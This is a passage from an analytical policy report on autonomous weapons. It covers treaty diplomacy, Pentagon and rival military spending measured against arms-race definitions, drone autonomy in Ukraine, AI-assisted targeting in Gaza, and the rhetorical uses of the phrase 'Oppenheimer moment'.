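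The new mandate also makes leaving the CCW harder, because until 2028 any hesitant government can say that the experts are already writing an instrument and that a second process would duplicate their work. Supporters who wait risk losing two more years while armies buy and use the weapons. They could reduce that risk by asking the General Assembly now for a resolution that starts negotiations automatically if the CCW has not agreed on a protocol by the end of 2028. Russia and the United States would then know that a veto in Geneva could only delay a treaty.

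The main objection to a treaty negotiated outside the CCW is that, without the United States, Russia and Israel, it would not bind the states whose weapons worry its supporters most. The CCW cannot bind them without their agreement either, so a treaty they have not joined should be compared with continued talks that they can stop. CCW talks do keep rival militaries negotiating with each other, and the definition agreed in September shows that they can settle some technical questions there. A treaty made elsewhere could use that definition and still proceed without the three states.

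How much such a treaty would achieve depends largely on the states in between. A treaty without France, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Türkiye and China would mostly restrain countries that have no autonomous weapons. If several of them joined, it would limit armies that are buying these weapons now and put some pressure on states that stayed out. Their votes on "an instrument" do not show whether they would join, because none of them has yet had to decide.

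## What spending and battlefield use show

What governments buy and use in war is better evidence of what they expect to need than their votes and working papers, which record what they say they want. This evidence can also be used to test the claim that they are already in an arms race. The claim is true only if at least two rivals are arming unusually fast and each is doing so because of the other.

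### The case against calling it a race

The best-known argument against the term "arms race" is *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS. Scharre took his test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25. The countries also had to be roughly comparable in strength and have closely linked foreign and defence policies.

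Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the last two conditions, but military AI did not meet the spending condition. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre thought "security dilemma" described the situation better, and he has kept to that view. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a later interview, reports that he puts AI at roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and sees an "adoption competition" between military organisations.

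The spending test is incomplete, however, because Wallace measured growth, while 0.7 percent is a share. A small item can double every year for some time before it noticeably changes the total. Budgets are also a poor measure of inexpensive weapons. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract, worth about $50 million, to supply Ukraine with 33,000 kits that let a drone home in on a target by itself, or roughly $1,500 per kit. At that price, fitting them to a million drones would cost $1.5 billion, or 0.15 percent of a trillion-dollar budget. Two countries could compete to field millions of such drones without either coming near Wallace's threshold.

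Other measures have problems too. CEPA, another Washington think tank, lists deployed systems, research spending, manufacturing capacity and business adoption as possible ways to measure an AI race, and warns that people can support almost any story by choosing carefully among them.

### The American budget for 2027

The American figures have changed a great deal since Scharre wrote. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $70 billion for drones and defences against them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Of this, $54.6 billion was for the 2027 budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests uncrewed systems and the software that coordinates them. DAWG had received $225.9 million for 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan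 under DAWG* (2026) puts the increase at 24,070 percent. It appears to be the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

That percentage exaggerates the change. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" the money for all unmanned efforts, including procurement, training and maintenance, so some of it would have gone to other offices in an earlier budget. A fairer comparison is with the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in 2026, which the new request exceeds about fourfold. This comparison is still imperfect, because the 2027 figure also covers "contested logistics", meaning the supply of forces under attack. But regrouping and relabelling are unlikely to account for the whole increase.

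Congress has not approved most of the money requested for the group. The Pentagon placed all but $1 billion of it in a separate bill that Republicans would have to pass by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in each chamber. In August, McDougall (2026), in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans*, found that none of the defence committees' bills included the reconciliation money, and that the group stood to lose more than any other item he listed.

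| Stage | Money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
|---|---|
| Received for 2026 | $0.23 billion |
| Requested for 2027, base budget | $1 billion |
| Requested for 2027, reconciliation | $53.6 billion |
| House appropriators' bill | $1 billion |
| Senate appropriators' bill | $3 billion in additional funding |

The House figure comes from a House Appropriations Committee bill summary, and the Senate figure from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If the Senate's $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the base request, the group would get between $1 billion and $4 billion. That is 4 to 18 times what it had in 2026, but less than a tenth of what the Pentagon wanted.

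In October, Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The November midterm elections made that less likely, and a reconciliation bill is probably no longer an option, according to *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thinks Congress is "out of time" to pass one (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

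The Pentagon could still find some of the money elsewhere. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that it might give up some "exquisite weapons and systems" to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Spending on autonomy would then grow while the total did not, and Wallace's test would not detect that growth.

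Whether total spending is growing at an arms-race pace depends on which figures are used. The full request of $1.5 trillion was 42 percent above the 2026 budget, well within the range of an arms race. The $1.1 trillion in the committees' bills is, by McDougall's figures, about 28 percent above the 2026 base budget, but only about 9 percent above everything Congress provided for 2026, which included one-time money from an earlier reconciliation bill. Coons expects a final figure closer to $1 trillion, roughly level with the 2026 total. Adjusting for inflation would lower the growth rate in every case.

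### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The present American effort began under President Biden in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By 2025 it was struggling, which Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes to stalled progress, criticism in Congress, and the lack of a permanent home or steady funding. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator late that year and moved its work into DAWG.

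"Autonomous" only loosely described what the Pentagon bought under Replicator. The first weapon it named, in May 2024, was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator picks the target on a screen. Under American policy, a weapon used that way is semi-autonomous. A budget line for autonomy is therefore a poor guide to how many of the weapons it funds would come under a treaty.

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, it is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to buy equipment and manage careers. Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, has until 1 October 2027 to reach "initial operational capability", the point at which the command can start doing its job. In a memo of 30 November, the team's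 leaders planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, Vincent reports, they expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

The command is thus a plan with a deadline but, so far, only a small part of the money its sponsors want. Even after Congress grants money, turning it into weapons is slow. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous one-time funding almost a year after Congress approved it.

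Deadlines can be dangerous even when no rival sets them. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose crashes killed 30 American service members during development. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. Project Agincourt has one year and an uncertain budget, so its managers could face similar pressure whatever China does.

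### China and Russia

China publishes no budget for autonomous weapons. The most careful public estimate of its military AI spending dates from 2021, when researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI-related contracts that Chinese military units and state arms companies had awarded in 2020. They concluded that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate leaves out secret contracts, and much of what it counts, such as software for maintenance or logistics, is not a weapon.

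Total military spending is easier to estimate. SIPRI put China's at $314 billion for 2024, up 7 percent after inflation. That growth rate is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race. It was the thirtieth annual increase in a row, so the growth began long before militaries were buying AI-guided drones.

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, ground robots and large underwater drones. The parade is good evidence that China is developing many kinds of uncrewed vehicles, but it shows little about how autonomous they are, because spectators could not see the software and some of the vehicles may have been prototypes or mock-ups.

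Russia easily meets the growth test. SIPRI estimates that its military spending rose by 38 percent in 2024, to $149 billion. President Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and would receive 1.4 million in 2024. But the war explains both figures, and most of those drones needed a human pilot. Many scholars follow the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who in 1958 defined an arms race as a competitive "peacetime" increase in armaments. By that definition, Russia and Ukraine are not in an arms race, because they are already at war.

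Wallace required abnormal growth on both sides at once. The public figures do not establish this for the United States and China, the two countries people usually have in mind. They do not rule it out for autonomous weapons in particular, because China publishes no figures for them and the United States counts ordinary drones under the same heading.

### Autonomy in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use drones that perform some tasks by themselves, but the evidence is much better for some tasks than for others.

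| Task the drone performs | Evidence that armies have used it in Ukraine |
|---|---|
| Homing on a target its operator has marked | Strong: several makers supply it, and both sides use it |
| Finding its way by camera when jamming blocks satellite signals | Strong, especially for longer flights |
| Pointing out likely targets to its operator | Good, though accuracy in combat is uncertain |
| Searching for, choosing and attacking a target alone | A few claims, mostly from makers or the enemy |

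Jamming drove the adoption of homing software, which guides a drone over the last stretch of its flight. In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian electronic warfare. A small attack drone is most likely to lose its radio signal near the end of its flight, where jammers protect the target and the drone drops so low that hills and buildings block the signal.

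Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers for a CSIS report of March 2025, which gives the usual estimate of how much homing software helps. She reports that piloted attack drones hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time, and drones with homing software 70 to 80 percent, so an army would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. These figures did not come from controlled trials, and some of the people who supplied them sell the software. They are still plausible, since Watling and Reynolds reported separately in 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's attack drones failed to reach their targets.

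Ukraine fielded few AI-enhanced drones at first. Bondar reports that it bought about 10,000 in 2024, out of nearly two million drones of all kinds, or one in 200. Auterion's 33,000 kits for 2025 were equal to less than 1% of the 4.5 million small attack drones that Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy that year. Other companies also supply such kits, and the share has probably risen since, but as of 2025 human pilots still flew the great majority of drones in the war.

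The evidence for weapons that choose their own targets is thin. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company behind the Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that the drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said in a published analysis that Russia's V2U, the drone that CSIS considers closest to full autonomy, could search for and select targets by itself. The V2U's computer was a commercial module from the American company Nvidia. Captured hardware can show that a drone has enough computing power to select targets, but that alone doesn't establish that a particular V2U chose whom or what it hit.

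In the well-documented cases a person still selects the target, which keeps those drones outside the September definition.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In the published accounts of Gaza, software proposed targets, people approved them, and crewed aircraft carried out many of the strikes. These accounts are evidence about how carefully people supervise target-recommendation systems, not evidence that Israel used autonomous weapons there.

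Israel has used at least two such systems. One, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to identify about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, a machine produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them.

The other, Lavender, rates individual people. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers did this knowing that the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases, which would mean that about 3,700 people on the list were marked by mistake.

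The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said its software only helped analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of approvals and rejections. The six officers were anonymous but described the same practices in detail. The military's denial depends partly on what counts as identifying someone.

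Less is public about Iran. Current and former Israeli officials told the Associated Press that AI had helped them sort intelligence before Israel's attack of June 2025. For the American campaign of 2026, the evidence is mainly Admiral Cooper's remarks on speed and reports of Maven's capacity, which don't show how much of that capacity the military used. The United States has not published how many strikes began with a machine's suggestion, how often officers rejected such suggestions, or how long they spent considering them. No public evidence shows whether software helped put the girls' school on the target list or keep it there.

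An attack that a person approves in 20 seconds is close to autonomous in practice. In September, American and Russian diplomats removed a human-review provision that would have applied to such approvals.

### What the programmes are answering

The second half of the arms race test concerns motive. The clearest evidence would be a programme document that names a rival's autonomous weapon and proposes one to match it. The main reasons given publicly are different.

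| Programme | What its sponsors said it was for |
|---|---|
| Replicator, 2023 | Overcoming China's advantage in ships, missiles and people |
| Drone request for 2027 | Catching up with methods seen in Ukraine |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, 2026 | Adapting as fast as Ukraine has |
| Senate spending bill for 2027 | Threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and changes in technology |
| Ukraine's homing drones | Getting through Russian jamming |

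Replicator comes nearest to showing that fear of a rival's autonomous weapons drives spending, because Hicks named China. But she wanted to offset the size of China's conventional forces. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, explaining the 2027 budget request, pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. Hegseth also cited Ukraine's example. Ukraine is a US partner, so both men were describing imitation of a successful army, which doesn't require fearing it.

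Some evidence points the other way. Trump's June memorandum mentions competitors' autonomous technologies, though no particular weapon. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through new technology, and in 2017 the researcher Elsa Kania found that Chinese strategists closely studied American plans for military AI. Russia announced a separate branch for uncrewed forces in December 2024, some months after Ukraine created one. The Senate bill includes an additional $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones, which is plainly a response to the drones that others have, whether or not they are autonomous.

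American officials have also worried for a decade about weapons that nobody had yet built. Scharre quotes Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, who asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. Fear of a system that a rival might build can drive spending as effectively as a system that exists. Hegseth's claim that military AI "is going to be a race", which Lawfare quotes, could have a similar effect in Beijing. Scharre advised governments against such statements because a competitor that believes them may cut its own testing short.

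Battlefield need explains Ukraine's purchases better than any other cause. Cheap civilian parts, such as the Nvidia module in the V2U, explain why so many countries can buy autonomous weapons at the same time. Industry influence is plausible but harder to demonstrate. Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sells autonomous weapons, and Elon Musk are co-directing Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of which technologies future wars will require. This gives two suppliers a say in what the Pentagon decides it needs. The study cannot explain the $54.6 billion request, which came five months earlier, though companies may have lobbied for it.

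Rivalry between the armed services might also push up spending, but the recent evidence for this is weak. The Army ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October, the day after Hegseth's speech (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). This could have been an attempt to keep control of its own drones, but the Army may also have been following Hegseth's plan for each service to set up a component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

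If the United States is buying drones to sink Chinese ships, it would still want them even if China promised to give up autonomous weapons. Ukraine would still face jamming if Russia scrapped every V2U. Mutual restraint is a good bargain when each side mainly fears the weapons that both would give up, but the public evidence suggests those weapons are only part of what these governments fear. This weakens both the hope that a treaty would remove the pressure to build and the governments' argument that rivals' autonomous weapons leave them no choice.

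The evidence on motives is biased because it comes from speeches, budget papers and press briefings, which officials write partly to persuade legislators. Ukraine is a persuasive example for that purpose, but classified plans may contain details of Chinese systems.

### What outsiders cannot see

In March 2021 a panel of UN experts reported that forces in Libya had hunted retreating fighters with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. The experts said users had programmed it to attack without a data link to the operator. They did not say that the Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or how they knew what mode it was in, but many newspapers concluded that a machine had chosen to kill people for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the Kargu's autonomous abilities, but after the report the company's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless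 an operator pressed a button.

Weapons makers have reason to promote a product's autonomy to attract armies and investors, and to stress human control of the same product to reassure journalists and export officials. Armies similarly have reason to exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to an enemy and play it down to a court. Wreckage seldom shows whether a weapon was operating autonomously, because the explosion may destroy the computer, and even an intact computer may have several modes and no record of which was on.

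Figures for autonomous weapons therefore count either drones that could be autonomous or money spent under that name. A software update could be enough for an army to take the step that a treaty is meant to prevent, so the figures above might not show whether a government has taken that step or decided against it.

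## Who has spoken of an "Oppenheimer moment", and to what end

The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" became common in discussions of AI in July 2023, when Christopher Nolan was promoting his film about the physicist. Ten days after Nolan used it, the head of a defence software company borrowed it to argue for building AI weapons. The following April, Austria's foreign minister used it to argue for a treaty limiting them.

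### What Nolan reported

On a panel in New York on 15 July 2023, after a screening of *Oppenheimer*, Nolan said the leading AI researchers he talked to "literally refer to this" as their Oppenheimer moment, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023). He did not name them. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* repeated the remark more fully in July 2026. In that version, Nolan added that the researchers were looking to history to learn what responsibilities scientists have when a new technology may have unintended consequences.

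The moderator, Chuck Todd, asked whether Silicon Valley really thought that way. According to ComingSoon, Nolan replied, "They say that they do," and added that Oppenheimer's story offered no easy answers.

Nolan was mainly talking about accountability. Hollywood's writers were on strike, partly over AI. Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'* quotes him connecting their dispute to the film, on the grounds that anyone who innovates with technology has to remain accountable for it. He also raised one military danger, that AI systems would eventually be in charge of nuclear weapons, but he didn't propose a treaty or a weapons programme.

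### Karp's case for building

Alex Karp runs Palantir, the company behind the Maven targeting software. Karp (2023) begins *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay published in the New York Times on 25 July, with Oppenheimer's doubts. He quotes Oppenheimer admitting that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue afterwards about what to do with it. He also quotes Oppenheimer's 1947 lecture, which said that physicists "have known sin".

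Karp concedes that nobody fully understands how large language models work, that fears about AI are "not unjustified", and that combining it with weapons brings risks. He still considers it a mistake to halt development, because America's adversaries will not, and he writes that "this is an arms race of a different kind, and it has begun."

Karp also complains about engineers who will write software to place advertisements but not to help the US Marines. Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018, and Microsoft's staff objected to an Army contract the following year. Karp thinks such people owe more to the country that made their fortunes possible. He takes from the game theorist Thomas Schelling the idea that the power to hurt is bargaining power. The essay, which began with a bomb-maker's regrets, ends by recommending the letter that helped to start work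 on the bomb, in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to look into an atomic weapon quickly.

Karp says openly that Palantir "has a stake in this debate", since armies and intelligence agencies use its products to select targets. Readers should know that he sells what he recommends, though that does not make his argument wrong. The next day Meyer (2023), in *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, noted that Karp had joined a growing number of people comparing AI with nuclear weapons, and saw many reasons to be cautious about his conclusion.

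Karp attacks a proposed six-month pause in developing more advanced AI, which more than 33,000 people had endorsed in an open letter. He never mentions a treaty on autonomous weapons. He even asks for "guardrails" on AI programs' ability to connect themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control, and wants the machine to remain "subordinate to its creator". A rule that a person must select each target could be one of those guardrails. However, if rivals will ignore every limit, as he predicts, his objection to the pause also applies to any guardrail that gives up a military advantage. Karp doesn't say which guardrails he would keep if China did without them.

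### Schallenberg in Vienna

Austria held its conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", on 29 and 30 April 2024. In his opening speech, the foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called the present the "Oppenheimer moment" of his generation and said it was time to agree on international rules to ensure human control. His reason was that technology was advancing at "racing speed" while politics lagged behind (Stop Killer Robots, *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*). He also warned that "the preventative window for such action is closing" (Klare, 2024, *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*).

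Schallenberg spoke to about 1,000 people, including delegates from 144 states. The other speakers included ministers, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave the keynote. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists 56 national delegations that made statements, including those of the United States, Russia, China and Britain. So the governments Schallenberg most needed to persuade were represented. The panellists were more sympathetic to him than the states were, because the organisers had invited mostly speakers who wanted binding rules.

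At the end, according to Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Alexander Kmentt, Austria's director for disarmament, read out a chair's summary. The summary used the comparison more precisely than the speech had. It attributed the danger to rivalry between states, with "geopolitical tensions" that could push a scientific advance onto a course that threatens "the future of humanity", and did not mention the makers of the technology.

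The summary closed with a "strong commitment" to work for an international legal instrument. A chair's summary expresses the chair's views, and the states did not negotiate this one. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* reports that Austria invited them to associate themselves with its key points before sending it to the UN Secretary-General. An AFP report, carried by Dawn as *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons*, attributed the commitment to "the group", which could suggest that 144 governments had made it.

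The states' own statements to the conference were more divided. Klare found near-universal agreement that using these weapons without lasting human control would be inconsistent with law and morality, but states disagreed about negotiating a treaty. Austria, Brazil, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and others wanted negotiations leading to one. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye, Britain and the United States wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, where any one of them could block a treaty. Varella (2024), writing for a group that campaigns for a ban, admitted in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 1, No. 1* that governments had shown less commitment in their national statements than the panellists had.

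Austria used softer wording when it sent its own views to the Secretary-General later that year, writing that this "could be" the Oppenheimer moment of our generation. It called for states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and weapons that select people as targets in a way that violates their dignity. The treaty would regulate all others.

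### Later uses, 2024–2026

Supporters of a treaty kept using the phrase. It came up at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, where the Austrian ambassador Gregor Schusterschitz repeated the 2026 deadline, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

American officials who wanted to build advanced AI tended to invoke the Manhattan Project rather than Oppenheimer. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025, Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Karp returned to the theme the same month in *The Technological Republic*, where he and Zamiska argue that the West will last only if the United States is better armed than anyone else. A critic in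 The Nation (2025) read the book as an endorsement of a new technological arms race.

The Oppenheimer comparison took on another use in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled over the company's refusal to lift its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a "God-complex" and wanting to control the military personally. But the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the Pentagon had no wish to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fortune, 2026). On weapons, the two sides disagreed less about the limit than about whether a supplier could impose it.

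Erik Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, takes the government's side. He works for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in the weapons maker Anduril. He asks readers to imagine that a private company, McBombalds, owned the atomic bomb in 1945. The company offers to demonstrate the bomb somewhere uninhabited but will not let President Truman use it on Japanese cities, and fits each bomb with a switch that disarms it near people. Torenberg argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, Anthropic is in the same position as McBombalds: the weapon exists, and the remaining question is "whom to entrust" with its use. He accepts that the US government will not always be the best steward, but thinks that anyone who objects must explain why someone else deserves the power more.

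The story is clever, but it differs from the dispute in two ways. McBombalds refuses the one use its customer wants, while Anthropic excluded particular uses and was willing to supply its models for other military work. McBombalds' bomb has also passed its test, whereas a commentator quoted in Fortune thought such models were "not ready for prime time", especially for fully autonomous weapons. Torenberg's conclusion is only about companies and their own government, so someone who wants a treaty could accept it and still ask that government to agree on limits with others.

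By the autumn of 2026, writers were debating the comparison itself. Gibbons writes that analysts have likened AI to more than fifty other things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, and that nuclear weapons have "won out". She finds the comparison useful as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president who can order a nuclear launch alone or the head of a company releasing a model. But she notes that nothing in nuclear history compares to releasing a powerful and improvable tool to the general public. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece of 4 December, draws the lesson that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a political responsibility.

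### One premise in common

Neither Schallenberg nor Karp set out his reasoning formally, so the table reconstructs both arguments. It includes one step that Schallenberg's argument needs but that he does not state in his best-known lines.

| | The case for a treaty (Schallenberg) | The case for building (Karp) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI weapons are coming, and soon | AI weapons are coming, and soon |
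| 2 | People can already see that they are dangerous | They are dangerous, but so is falling behind |
| 3 | Rivals can agree on limits and will mostly keep them (unstated) | Rivals will go ahead whatever we do |
| 4 | Limits are easier to agree before the weapons spread | The side that has them can deter and bargain |
| Conclusion | Agree on rules now | Build now |

The first premise is the same in both columns, and Karp accepts much of what Schallenberg believes about the danger. Which argument is stronger depends on the third premise, about whether rivals would keep to limits. If they would, Karp's reason for hurrying mostly disappears. Otherwise, Schallenberg's treaty would restrain only the states that obey it.

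Schallenberg and Karp disagree about how likely a rival is to show restraint. In the trust game described earlier, a state should hold back only if it puts that chance above two-thirds. Schallenberg's position depends on a treaty being able to raise the chance above that threshold, while Karp's statement that "They will proceed" implies that the chance is zero. The Oppenheimer comparison favors neither position, because nuclear history includes both an arms race and later agreements to limit it.

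Neither man offers much evidence on the point. Karp asserts what adversaries will do. Austria's submission proposes regular reviews of how states carry out the treaty, but does not explain how one army would discover that another had changed its drones' software. Alexander Hoppenbrouwers criticised the same weakness in RUSI's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference*, warning that states opposed to autonomous weapons might write rules too strict for anyone else to join, producing a treaty in force only where the weapons do not exist. He suggested a lenient treaty with stricter voluntary measures alongside it. That looks less practical now than it did in 2024, since the United States declined even a voluntary text in February 2026.

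Karp's fourth premise is also hard to reconcile with his third. He writes that a credible threat of force is often the foundation of effective negotiation with an adversary. If adversaries can be brought to negotiate, some might negotiate about weapons, and a government could build AI weapons partly to trade them away. Karp does not consider this possibility, and it would be a slow and risky route to a treaty. But it shows that a person could accept most of his argument without permanently rejecting limits.

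### What the comparison adds, and its costs

The phrase is useful to diplomats because it conveys urgency, and the word "moment" implies a deadline. *Ethik und Militär* also interprets it as an appeal to political leaders' sense of responsibility. It appealed to editors more than "two-tier approach", the CCW's term for banning some weapons and regulating others, would have. AFP led with it, and so did Bloomberg, whose report, *AI takes center stage in target selection* (Tirone, 2024), opened with a warning that regulators might not have much time left.

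The phrase is also easy to turn around, because its users have different parts of the story in mind.

| User | Closest point in the bomb's history | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan | After the war, when its makers looked back | Scientists | Accept responsibility |
| Karp | 1939, when Einstein wrote to Roosevelt | Engineers and the state | Build |
| Schallenberg | 1945–46, before a second state had the bomb | Governments | Agree on a treaty |
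| Torenberg | Mid-1945, before Hiroshima | The US government | Refuse conditions set by the maker |

Autonomous weapons have developed in small steps, from ship-defence guns to the Harpy to homing drones, and an army may take the next step by updating software. The idea of a single decisive moment therefore describes the spread of autonomy poorly. The first atomic test happened on a known date at a known place, but nobody will be able to say when the moment for autonomous weapons began or ended.

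The 2026 target is about to pass, and the experts in Geneva now have until 2028. Campaigners who said that time was running out must either explain why there is still time or argue that rules will be worth having even after it has run out. The second argument is defensible, since states banned anti-personnel mines long after armies had laid millions of them, but it gives up most of the urgency that made the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" attractive.

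The comparison also suggests destruction on the scale of the atomic bomb, which destroyed a whole city, although a drone that picks out a tank destroys only that tank. Autonomous weapons might cause far more harm if armies used them in great numbers or if machines started a war by reacting to each other, and Austria does mention unintended escalation. But a sceptical defence minister who is thinking of a missile-defence gun can dismiss a warning about "the future of humanity" without considering these particular dangers.

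Finally, the phrase bears the name of a scientist, although governments decided what to do with the bomb. In the scene from Nolan's film that Torenberg retells, Oppenheimer says he has blood on his hands, and Truman answers that the people of Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Scientists and companies have some power to refuse, as Google's employees showed in 2018, but the Anthropic dispute shows the limits of that power. A federal judge called the government's treatment of the company retaliation, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. Even so, by September the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. A maker's refusal can delay a military and raise its expenses, but it cannot decide what the military uses while other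 suppliers are willing. Schallenberg avoided this problem by addressing ministers.

### Whether it moved any government

There appears to be no public evidence that the comparison changed any government's position. Neither the reports on the Vienna conference nor Austria's submission names a state persuaded by the comparison.

Austria already supported a binding treaty when Schallenberg spoke. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed negotiations on one in 2018, and the Austrian parliament passed an all-party motion in favour of a treaty on 17 April 2024, twelve days before his speech. The 144 states had accepted their invitations before they heard him. The United States and Russia already opposed binding rules in the CCW, and they still do. Support for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons hardly changed between the autumn before the conference and the autumn after it, and the largest change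 since then has been the American switch to voting no.

The evidence that the comparison encouraged building is hardly stronger. The Pentagon announced Replicator a month after Karp's essay appeared, but a plan on that scale probably took longer to prepare. Gibbons collects examples of American officials using the language of the Manhattan Project, but they may have chosen it to sell a policy they already favoured.

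The conference's closing commitment is easier to find in later texts than the phrase "Oppenheimer moment". A pledge prepared for the 2024 International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent repeats the commitment almost word for word, promising to work "with urgency and with all interested stakeholders" for a legal instrument. Signing was voluntary, and a government that already wanted a treaty could sign without changing its position.

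## What the history of nuclear arms control supports

People who compare the present with Oppenheimer's time usually mean 1945 and 1946, when governments might have limited nuclear weapons before a second country had them. Oppenheimer took part in three decisions about early restraint. In June 1945 he advised against withholding the bomb. In 1946 he helped write a plan for international control, which failed, and in 1949 he argued unsuccessfully against building the hydrogen bomb. Most of the treaties that did limit nuclear weapons came in 1963 or later, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had about 30,000 between them.

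### June 1945: advice on using the bomb

The physicist James Franck led a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. Germany had surrendered, and the committee wanted the government to consider what would follow a surprise atomic attack on Japan. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) doubted that the United States could stay ahead for long, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science and a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. They expected rivals to catch up in three or four years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

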